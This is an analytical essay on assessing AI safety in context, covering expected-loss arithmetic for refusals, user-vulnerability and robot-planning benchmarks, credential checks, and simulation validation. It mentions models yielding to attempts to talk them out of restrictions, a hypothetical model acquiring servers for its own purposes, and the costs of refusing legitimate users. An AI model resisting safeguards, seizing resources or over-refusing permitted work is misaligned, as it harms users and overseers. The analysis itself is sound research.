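Upstream assessments concentrate on capabilities. For example, a framework from Google DeepMind covers AI models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves. McDermid and colleagues point out that this capability is not a hazard in the engineering sense, because the extra copies might do harm, search for biological markers of cancer, or make pictures of cats. Nobody can assess the benefit or risk without knowing the application. They make a similar point about failure rates. Some AI models gave way to tens of percent of the attempts to talk them out of their restrictions,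 whereas engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations. Whether such an AI model is acceptable still depends on what it can affect, however alarming the comparison looks.

Engineers in traditional fields have also tried to assess parts before knowing how they will be used. A standard for road vehicles allows a company to analyse a part as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice, and give the example of an electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one for the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. If a motor suddenly stops, the effect on the steering may be very different depending on whether it drives one wheel or a whole axle. The company has to analyse every arrangement that a customer might choose, which is more work than analysing one real car.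 A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Still, developers cannot wait until they know every use of an AI model, and some upstream concerns, such as theft of the model, affect all uses. McDermid and colleagues therefore want upstream tests to produce information that downstream engineers can use. If tests show that an AI model for cars performs worse on unfamiliar roads, engineers should ask whether the differences between French and German road signs, or between American and British roads, are enough to cause a dangerous manoeuvre. They also warn that two AI models trained on the same data may have the same weaknesses, so using one to check the other may add little protection.

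The hospital could use both kinds of information. Suppose the developer of the nursing assistant reports that its AI model often misreads unusual drug abbreviations. The developer cannot know whether this will hurt anybody, but the hospital can find out which abbreviations its recovery room uses and whether the pharmacist would notice a mistake before the nurse gave the dose.

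## Whether the effect of an output can be read off the output

A developer testing an AI model before release can read its outputs but cannot see how people will use them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the outputs people misuse often look exactly like the ones they put to good use. If they are right, training a model not to produce outputs that look harmful will not prevent all misuse.

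Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick somebody into opening a harmful web page or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click on a link. An honest colleague could send the same words. The harm comes from the linked page, which was not in the input to the AI model that wrote the email. They conclude that developers can stop an AI model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails.

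Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hard parts of making biological weapons are practical, such as obtaining materials and handling them in a laboratory, and that most of the questions that come up along the way concern ordinary biology. The only way to ensure that an AI model never helps is to have it refuse to assist with any bioengineering. Even an AI model that never wrote anything false could help spread disinformation, because a propagandist could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

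The AI model in these examples has no input that distinguishes the harmful case from the harmless one, just as the dosing program has none that distinguishes two patients with identical charts. Answers that are harmless individually can also be combined to cause harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that an attack may consist of many ordinary tasks, and that only the attacker's own software contains the plan that connects them.

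Narayanan and Kapoor aim the argument mainly at misuse, and they allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so AI models should refuse to make them. They also list copyrighted text that an AI model has memorised. They originally listed intimate images of people who had not consented, but a reader pointed out that an AI model has no information about whether anyone consented. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, and now use such images as an example of their rule instead of an exception. They still think it reasonable for developers to refuse all requests for nudes, because that refusal inconveniences users much less than a refusal to write emails would. The reader's objection also seems to apply to copyrighted text, since the person asking for a chapter may be its author.

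### The cost of treating everyone alike

We can make this comparison of costs exact. Suppose that a share p of the people who send a certain request mean harm, and that the AI model receives the same text from all of them. Let h be the cost of helping a harmful user and b the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Because the input is the same, the AI model has to answer everyone with the same probability, q. The expected loss per request is:

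q·p·h + (1 − q)·(1 − p)·b

The expected loss is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. The minimum is therefore the smaller of p·h, the expected loss from always answering, and (1 − p)·b, the expected loss from always refusing.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 users who send a given request means harm, and helping that user does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. If b is the harm from refusing one legitimate user, then over 10,000 requests, always answering does 1,000b of harm and always refusing does 9,999b, so the AI model should answer. If answering and refusing are the only options, training cannot reduce the average harm below 0.1b per request. Refusing is better when the fraction of users who mean harm exceeds b/(b + h), where h is the harm from helping one of them. In this example, that threshold is 1 in 1,001.

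The formula also accounts for the exceptions. Nobody has a legitimate use for sexual images of children, so refusing to produce them causes no loss, and the minimum expected loss is zero. Refusing to produce intimate images of adults causes some loss, but not very much, and refusing to write emails causes a great deal.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes a newsletter on AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that people can sometimes improve safety by intervening directly on the model. Other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the place of use, and he thinks blanket statements that exclude either kind are unhelpful.

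The arithmetic supports him when the possible harm is very large. Keep p at 1 in 10,000, but suppose h is 1,000,000b, as it might be for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The expected loss per request is now 100b if the AI model always answers and slightly less than b if it always refuses. A developer who trains the model to refuse removes 99% of the expected loss. Some loss remains because legitimate researchers go without answers, but it would be odd to deny that the training made the model safer.

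Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the lowest expected loss is seldom zero, and O'Keefe is right that training can sometimes greatly reduce it. The remaining disagreement is about the sizes of p, h and b, which differ from one kind of request to another.

The case for intervening on the AI model is stronger still when we consider that requests differ in wording, and that the wording is evidence about the sender. Someone who asks for an email in a bank's name requesting customers' passwords is much more likely to be a criminal than someone who asks for a deadline reminder, so an AI model can refuse the first request and fulfill the second. Criminals can disguise their requests, but this takes effort and may produce a less convincing email. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training can "create friction against casual threat actors".

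An AI model can also give a more careful answer rather than simply answering or refusing. Suppose this would halve the harm, and each legitimate user would lose only 1% of what they would lose from a refusal. In the first example, the expected loss then falls from 0.1b to about 0.06b.

The harm from helping a phisher, h, depends on the environment. If email filters stop 99 of every 100 phishing emails, h might fall from 1,000b to 10b, and always answering would then do only 0.001b of harm per request. The filters work equally well on emails that criminals write themselves. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be downstream of the AI model, in email scanners, browsers and operating systems. They admit that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society.

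h should also include only harm that would not have happened anyway. If a criminal can get the same help from another AI model, refusing him prevents no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call this additional harm the *marginal risk*. In 2024 they reported that openly released AI models added little risk by finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but substantial risk by producing intimate images without consent.

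Their judgement about vulnerabilities is out of date. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restricting access may help in the short run, but they expect openly available models to catch up within months. They therefore want governments to invest in protecting schools, hospitals and power grids. For biology, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking of dangerous substances, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

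The argument from missing information is weaker when the danger comes from the AI model itself. A phisher has information about the purpose of his email that the AI model lacks. But if training has produced an AI model that tries to acquire servers for purposes of its own, those purposes are inside the model, and developers may be able to detect them or train them away without knowing anything about its users. How often the model requests unneeded servers on a fixed set of inputs depends only on the model, although whether it obtains them also depends on the environment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such catastrophes as speculative and say that the primary defence against them is also downstream.

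### The same answer for different users

Harm can also depend on the user when nobody has bad intentions. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. They put 48 questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions covered topics such as managing debt and buying a home, and did not mention the user's circumstances.

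People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. Another AI model, o3, then rated every answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client whose profile it could read.

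Without a client profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for those with high vulnerability. For clients in between, scores fell by about a point for health advice and stayed roughly the same for financial advice.

Real users often mention something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. It made no significant difference whether they added the facts that professionals considered most relevant or the facts that regular users of AI said they would be most likely to mention, because the two lists were nearly the same.

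No human experts checked o3's ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Scores did not fall for low-vulnerability clients, which shows that a profile did not simply make o3's ratings harsher. But o3 may have reacted to signs of hardship in a profile without assessing how the advice would affect that client. The experiments also used single questions, whereas a good adviser would ask the client some questions before recommending anything.

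The second experiment leaves open whether the AI models lacked important facts or failed to use the facts they had. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, found that AI models often failed to use the facts they had. They told 18 AI models about the user directly, drawing on 157 profiles of medical conditions and criminal records. An order for beer, for example, is routine for most adults but dangerous if the user is pregnant. The AI models were supposed to refuse 1,507 requests that were dangerous for the user in the profile, and to fulfil 429 requests from users with no such condition or record.

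On average, the models refused 18.6% of the dangerous requests and 18.4% of the benign ones, so the profiles made almost no difference to the average refusal rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused dangerous requests most often, refused 63.8% of them and 30.5% of the benign ones.

These AI models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring used by In and colleagues is also debatable. They count only a refusal as safe, though a pregnant user might benefit more from a warning. They also expect a model to refuse to advise anyone convicted of arson on lighting a fire, even though some of those people only want to go camping. They report that a simple remedy, having the models reason step by step, made them safer.

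### The same action in different scenes

The effect of a robot's action depends on the objects and people around it. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous if the child can reach the table, whereas shutting it in a drawer achieves the goal without giving the child access.

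The DESPITE benchmark contains 12,279 planning tasks. Each task includes a formal description of a scene and a list of the conditions under which particular actions are dangerous. For example, placing a knife on the table is dangerous if a child is near the table. The AI model receives the scene description but not the list, and writes a plan. Ordinary software then checks whether the plan achieves the goal and whether any step meets one of the danger conditions.

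Zhang and colleagues tested 23 AI models on a harder set of 1,044 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but produced a dangerous plan for more than 28%. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting did best, with 81.4% of its workable plans being safe, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Planning ability also improved much faster than awareness of danger. Among 18 open-source AI models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of tasks with a workable plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%. The share in which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. Multiplying the two shares closely estimates how often a model completes a task safely. Larger models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

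Some of the dangers were social. In one task, a delivery robot interrupted a church service when it should have waited. Tasks with social dangers needed shorter plans than those with physical dangers, but made up a larger share of the tasks that most AI models failed to complete safely.

Unlike the AI model that writes a phishing email, these planners had the relevant facts in their input, so better training could in principle eliminate their mistakes. To distinguish safe plans from dangerous ones, the checker needed both the actions and an environment model, in which people had written down where the child was and what would endanger her.

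### Supplying the missing context

If the text of a request doesn't show who sent it, a company can ask, but a user can falsely claim to be a nurse or a security researcher. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes relying on verified credentials instead. The system would sort the AI model's answers into risk categories and check whether the user has the credential that the category requires. Everyday answers would need no credential, advanced virology might require confirmation from a research institution, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

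The rule "Only accounts with the right credential receive answers in this category" is a condition on the interface, so in Jackson's terms it is a specification. To conclude that nobody comes to harm, we also have to assume that the people with credentials do no harm with the answers, which is an assumption about the environment.

OpenAI already does something like this for cybersecurity. Its programme, now called Daybreak, gives users with higher levels of verification access to more permissive AI models. In one test reported in it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards answered 1.5% of sensitive security requests, and the version for Daybreak's Blue tier answered about 2%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for vetted users, answered 57.3%.

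OpenAI requires applicants to verify their identity, accept continuous monitoring and sign a binding agreement. Since September 2026, they have also needed a hardware security key. OpenAI also considers their intended use and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. In its coding app, approved users have to switch on reduced refusals for a request. SecurityBrief UK reports that safeguards against requests that could support real-world harm still apply to verified users.

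We can extend the earlier formula to show when such a check is worthwhile. Let t be the share of harmful users who pass the check and f the share of legitimate users who fail it. If the AI model answers only those who pass, the expected loss per request is:

p·t·h + (1 − p)·f·b

Take p = 1 in 10,000 again, and suppose that 10% of harmful users pass.

| Cost of helping a harmful user | Legitimate users who fail | Answer everyone | Refuse everyone | Answer those who pass |
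|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000b | 5% | 0.1b | 1b | 0.06b |
| 1,000b | 20% | 0.1b | 1b | 0.21b |
| 1,000,000b | 5% | 100b | 1b | 10.05b |

In the first row, the check reduces the loss. In the second, more legitimate users fail the check, perhaps because they work for themselves or don't want to send a company their passport, so the AI model would do better to answer everyone. In the third, the check is far better than answering everyone but about ten times worse than refusing everyone. It is worth using only if fewer than about 1 in 100 harmful users can pass. The most dangerous knowledge therefore needs a much stricter check than ordinary sensitive knowledge, and sometimes no available check will be strict enough.

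*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of refusals in biology, similarly recommends keeping some restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers. It lists several ways a check can fail: researchers may share their credentials, outsiders may fake them, and institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff. The most basic difficulty is that a company can verify a person's identity much more easily than her intentions. A hardware key makes it harder for a thief to use a biologist's account, but it doesn't stop a biologist who intends harm from using her own.

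A company can learn something about a user's intentions by watching an account over time. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to prevent it one request at a time. An account may have made hundreds of requests, and investigators may be able to connect them to an attack that has happened. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. But the evidence may arrive only after someone has been harmed, and none of this works for an AI model that people can download and run privately.

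Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extensive access to a user's data would help an AI model infer what the user intends. They object that this violates the principle of least privilege, according to which a program should have only the access it needs, and gives data thieves a better target. An AI model with information about the debts and illnesses of the vulnerable clients in Kempermann and colleagues' study could give them safer advice, but these clients might also suffer most if the information leaked.

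### Bounds that depend on a labeller

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) aim to prove a bound on the probability that a language model's answer to a fixed prompt is harmful. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers.

They define "harmful" using what they call a *safety oracle*, which labels a piece of text 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. (It is unrelated to the Oracles that only answer questions.) The safety oracle can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a group of human moderators. The mathematics works with any of these because it uses only the labels.

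The standard method is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones. If none of n answers is harmful, the upper bound on the probability, with confidence 1 − α, is:

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

If all 10,000 sampled answers are harmless, the 99% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful answer is zero to about 0.053%.

Nazeri and colleagues give a better lower bound on the probability that an AI model produces a harmful answer. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token (a word or part of a word), and steer the search towards branches that look likely to contain harmful text. For each harmful answer they find, they calculate the probability that the model would produce it without steering. If they find two harmful answers with probabilities of 1 and 3 in a million, the total probability of a harmful answer is at least 4 in a million. If the steering is bad,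 the bound is less informative but still true, because any harmful answers that the search misses could only increase the total.

A lower bound can show that an AI model is at least a certain amount of trouble, but a buyer who wants reassurance needs an upper bound. Suppose the buyer has the figure of 0.053%, and wants to know how often an answer will actually hurt somebody. An answer that hurts somebody was labelled either harmful or harmless, so:

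P(harm) ≤ P(labelled harmful) + P(harm and labelled harmless)

Sampling bounds only the first term. If 0.5% of answers hurt their readers although the labeller considers them harmless, the total is 0.553%. More samples can lower only the first term, just as making a program more reliable does not correct a false assumption about its environment. To reduce the second term, somebody has to find out what happens to the people who read the answers.

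The method also assumes that an answer with a harmful beginning is harmful whatever comes next. This is true by definition if the labeller looks for forbidden words, but it isn't generally true of the answer's effects. For example, if an answer tells a nurse to give 10 mg, then says that this was a mistake and the correct dose is 1 mg, a nurse who reads to the end gives the right dose.

A labeller who sees only the text also has to give an answer the same label for every reader. Kempermann and colleagues' ratings show how much this can matter. Suppose a company uses o3 as the labeller and counts scores of 3 or less as harmful. An answer that scores 5 for a generic user counts as harmless, but if o3 also reads the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the same answer may score 3 and count as harmful. The company could then correctly calculate two very different bounds for the same AI model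 and prompt.

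## Whether a description of the environment can earn trust

To prove that an answer harms nobody, a company would have to describe the people who read it as well as the AI model, and the proof would be only as reliable as the description. Engineers in other fields have faced this problem for decades because they rely on simulations of things that are too expensive or dangerous to try out, such as spacecraft and nuclear waste dumps. They have had to develop ways of deciding how far to trust a description of the world.

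### Checking a simulation

Suppose a hospital wants to simulate how much of a painkiller remains in a patient's body, so that a program can time the next dose. In its environment model, the amount halves every three hours, so 4 mg of an 8 mg dose should remain after three hours and 2 mg after six.

Engineers first check that the code contains the right equation, and then that it solves the equation accurately. In each time step, the simulation removes the drug at the rate that applied when the step began. With steps of one hour, it gives 3.64 mg after three hours. With steps of one minute, it gives 3.99 mg, which is close enough to the correct 4 mg. The code is the same in both runs, so inspecting it would not reveal the error.

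Neither check involves a patient, so engineers also validate the model by comparing its predictions with measurements. If a patient with weak kidneys takes nine hours to clear half the drug, about 5 mg will remain after six hours instead of the predicted 2 mg, however accurately the computer solves the equation. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that people can check code and numerical solutions with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

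A description that fits one set of conditions can also fail badly under another. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, whose equation came from tests with pieces of about 3 cubic inches. Their own slides listed the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. Crater predicted deep damage to the shuttle's tiles, but the engineers discounted this because they thought the program usually exaggerated. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

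### NASA's standard

NASA's guidance on simulations stems from the investigation of that accident, according to a summary by GlobalSpec. In the current version of its standard, NASA-STD-7009B, NASA (2024) sets out what a project must do before it bases a critical decision on a simulation. Applied to the hospital, the main steps would be:

1. *State the intended use.* The hospital records which part of the world the simulation represents, which conditions it should cover and which decision it will inform. Here, the use is timing repeat doses for adults on the surgical ward.
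2. *Assess how critical it is.* This depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A program that sets doses from the simulation alone is more critical than a graph that a doctor consults along with other evidence.
3. *Set acceptance criteria.* For example, 95% of predictions must be within 0.5 mg of the measured amount. The standard leaves the figures to the project.
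4. *Record the assumptions,* with the reasons for them and their consequences. One is that every patient clears the drug at the same rate.
5. *Compare the design with the world.* A kidney specialist would probably object to that assumption at this point, before anyone had written any code.
6. *Verify the code and the solution.* The hospital also records the range of inputs for which the solution is accurate.
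7. *Compare the results with measurements.* The range of inputs for which they agree is the *domain of validation*. The hospital has to examine the quality of the measurements as rigorously as it examines the simulation.
8. *State the permissible uses.* These follow from the assumptions and the tested ranges, and the staff compare each proposed use with them. If the hospital measured only adults with healthy kidneys, using the simulation for anyone else is an extrapolation.

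The hospital must also record which changes in the real system would make the simulation obsolete, such as a switch to a slow-release version of the drug.

Most of these requirements are for record-keeping, and a team could keep excellent records of a poor simulation. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* explains that NASA grades projects on several factors, from level 0 for insufficient evidence to level 4. But according to an early version of the standard, quoted in slides from NASA (2010), its scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale assesses the results and the rigour of the work behind them, on the premise that more rigorous work generally deserves more belief. Five of NASA's ten centres objected to adopting the standard in 2008, but it has lasted, and NASA (2026) has issued a new handbook for applying it.

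### The FDA's guidance on AI models

In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar procedure for AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Such a model often serves as an environment model, because it predicts how patients will respond. The guidance's main ideas come from ASME V&V 40, a standard that mechanical engineers wrote for simulations of medical devices.

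The company defines the question it wants to answer, then the *context of use*, which is the AI model's exact role in answering it. Next it assesses the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, and documents the results and any departures from it. Finally it decides whether the AI model is adequate for that context.

One example in the guidance is a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. An AI model predicts which trial participants have a low risk of the reaction and can go home after a dose. Relying on the model is high-risk because it alone determines who goes home, and a participant who has the reaction at home may not get treatment in time. If the evidence for the model turns out to be too weak, the company can collect more, or it can reduce the model's influence by also using other evidence about each participant.

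The guidance is not binding, and in mid-2026 FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA and its European counterpart issued ten joint principles in January, including a risk-based approach. By July, high-level departures had made it uncertain how quickly the FDA's AI plans would move forward, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so a final version of the guidance may use the new term.

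### Confirmation without proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that no procedure can show a description of the environment to be true. Their main examples come from the study of groundwater and rocks. The American government wanted to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and contractors were calling simulations of the site "verified" or "validated".

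"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes et al., 1994) defines verifying a statement as establishing its truth, and argues that this is possible only in a *closed* system, where nothing outside the description can affect the result. Mathematics is closed in this sense. A rock formation is not, because nobody can measure how easily water flows through every part of it, and drilling enough holes to find out would change the flow.

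They illustrate this with the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because her mother has died. She described her intentions truthfully but left out what might interfere with them. In Jackson's terms, the environment assumption E was incomplete, as it was when the moon set off the missile alarm at Thule.

A successful prediction doesn't prove the description either. The speaker may be at home revising even though it's sunny. Two different descriptions can make the same prediction, and errors within a description can cancel out.

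Suppose nurses measure 2 mg of the painkiller in a patient's body six hours after an 8 mg dose. The patient may have absorbed all 8 mg and cleared half of what remained every three hours, or absorbed only 4 mg and cleared half every six. Both explanations fit the measurement, but the first predicts 0.5 mg after twelve hours and the second predicts 1 mg. A second measurement at twelve hours would distinguish them, though other descriptions would always fit both measurements.

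Modellers often adjust a simulation until it fits half the data, then test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues report that the test usually fails and that the modellers then adjust the simulation again, so the second half of the data becomes part of the fitting. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five groundwater simulations that researchers had checked years later against what happened. None had made accurate predictions, typically because the basic understanding of the site was wrong or conditions had changed unexpectedly.

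They propose the term *confirmation*, which comes in degrees. A description is more likely to be sound if its successful predictions are more numerous and varied. They add that the same is no doubt true of many simulations in biology, economics and AI.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that experts variously called validation essential, possible and impossible. Much of this disagreement is about what the word means. Engineers usually reply that a simulation only has to be adequate for a given purpose, and NASA defines validation this way, as the degree of accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses". The two descriptions of the painkiller show why this is reasonable. If the patient tolerates 10 mg and gets a second 8 mg dose after twelve hours, the total is 8.5 mg on one description and 5 mg on the other. Both totals are under the limit, so either description is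 adequate for approving the second dose, although at least one is false.

Oreskes and colleagues considered this reply. They object that the Yucca Mountain team, by defining the purpose as compliance with federal regulations, assumed that the regulations were adequate. If the purpose is an acceptable margin of error, somebody has to choose the margin, and may be tempted to widen it if the data cannot meet a stricter one.

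The engineers seem right that a simulation only needs to be adequate, as Barwise argued about calculations for bridges. But the claim that a simulation will be adequate next year is also a prediction about an open system. The groundwater simulations fitted past data well, and their users presumably thought they were adequate.

### What trials without failure can show

A buyer might hope to avoid the description altogether by testing the system in the real world. The difficulty is how many tests this takes. As with sampled answers, the calculation starts from the probability of n independent trials without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on each trial. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this 5%:

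(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to self-driving cars in 2016. At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Self-driving cars would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died, because the relative error in a count is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

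Less serious crashes happen more often, so they take less driving to measure. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of the taxis' driving with benchmarks for human drivers. They found about 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human average. To conclude that the taxis also prevent deaths, we have to make a plausible assumption about the world, that deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries.

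Some software has to be so reliable that testing it for long enough is impractical. In the early 1990s Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion hours. By the same formula, this requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and any change to the program would in principle mean starting the test again.

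They also considered combining several programs written by different teams. If each of three programs failed once in 1,000 hours, and the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistakes, and ruling this out by experiment would take as much testing as before.

A simulator can cover 3 billion miles in a short time, and if nobody dies, the upper bound on the death rate is one per billion simulated miles. But suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that arises once in 50 million miles and always kills someone. The real death rate is then at least 2 per 100 million miles, almost twice the human average, and no amount of simulated driving will reveal it. This example illustrates Smith's objection that a simulator has the same blind spots as its designers. To rule out such omissions by observation alone,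 engineers would need about as much real driving as the simulator was supposed to replace.

Engineers can do better by testing the simulator in parts. They can compare its braking distances and sensor readings with real ones, which takes only thousands of measurements. The bound for the whole car then depends on an argument that the parts cover everything that matters and combine in reality as they do in the simulator.

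### Environments that nobody can list

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) explain why methods that work well for computer chips have trouble with self-driving cars. A chip exchanges a known set of signals with its surroundings. Engineers may not know which signals will arrive, but they can let the environment model send any of them at any time. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they may be unable to list even the variables, let alone their possible values.

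A description of the environment that allows every behaviour also fails. If an oncoming driver may swerve across the line at any time, the verifier will find a possible crash on every two-way road and will pass only a parked car. Seshia and colleagues warn that so many false alarms make verification useless in practice. The designers can remove the alarms by assuming that other drivers stay in their lane, but this assumption is false for some drivers.

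One remedy is to describe effects without listing their causes. Ice, oil and wet leaves all make a road slippery. Designers can assume only that the tyres can slow the car by at least 2 metres per second each second. This assumption also covers slippery substances that nobody thought of, as long as the tyres can still brake that hard. Ammann (2025) makes the general point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a description can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" may be true, and enough for a proof, without specifying the actual temperature.

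Another way to assume less about the environment is to prove only that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) suggest may be practical in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. For example, engineers might prove that a car brakes whenever its own map contains an obstacle within stopping distance. They would not have to describe the street, but the theorem would no longer cover obstacles missing from the map.

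### Learning the description from data

Designers can also learn an environment model from observations. Seshia and colleagues had people drive in simulators and used the data to build models of human drivers. They stress that the description must include the uncertainty in what a system has learned, and that the conclusion must reflect it.

A small uncertainty in a probability can produce a large uncertainty in predictions based on it. Suppose engineers watch a car merge into traffic 400 times, and the other driver makes room 372 times, or 93%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 90.5% to 95.5%. If drivers behave independently, the chance that at least one of the next ten fails to make room is 52% using the single estimate, but ranges from 37% to 63% using the interval. Seshia and colleagues recommend descriptions that give each probability as a range, like the range for the nurse's errors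 in the dosing example.

Russell and colleagues warn that guarantees about learning require prohibitively large samples. A standard theorem shows why. Suppose a learner chooses from N possible descriptions one that fits all n of its observations. With 95% confidence, it will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases if:

n ≥ (ln N + 3)/ε

A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent 2 to the power of 16 billion descriptions. The theorem then requires about 110 trillion observations to get ε down to 1 in 10,000.

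Engineers can get the same assurance much more easily by testing the finished description on new cases after training. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 cases without an error are enough to bound the error rate at 1 in 10,000, however large the network, so the sample size is often manageable. But both calculations assume that the cases in use come from the same source as the cases in the test, a setting that Russell and colleagues call "somewhat unrealistic".

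Learned descriptions are already useful for comparisons. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used a video-generating AI model as a simulator for a two-armed robot. The simulator predicted which of eight versions of the robot's control program would do better, including with unfamiliar objects, and the team checked its predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between versions, but a buyer who needs an upper limit on failures needs the predicted failure rates to be accurate.

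Ammann describes another Google DeepMind robot, which learned table tennis in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to describe, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. In 2024 the robot played 29 matches against people and won 13. It won every match against beginners and none against advanced players. The approximation was adequate for a friendly game, but Ammann notes that its error had no certified limit.

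### Monitoring assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that hands control to a backup when an assumption fails, which requires assumptions that the monitor can check. Seshia and colleagues want designers to look for assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can monitor efficiently. Ideally, designers would use the weakest sufficient assumptions, but these may involve something no sensor can detect, such as another driver's intentions, so designers may have to use stronger assumptions that the system can check.

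A monitor has to raise the alarm while there is still time to act. In a design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller normally runs the system, and before each step, software checks that a backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 65 metres away, and the backup can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Holding that speed for another second would leave 45 metres, so the software allows the advanced controller to do so. Holding it for a second more would leave only 25 metres, so the backup takes over and stops the car 5 metres short of the lorry.

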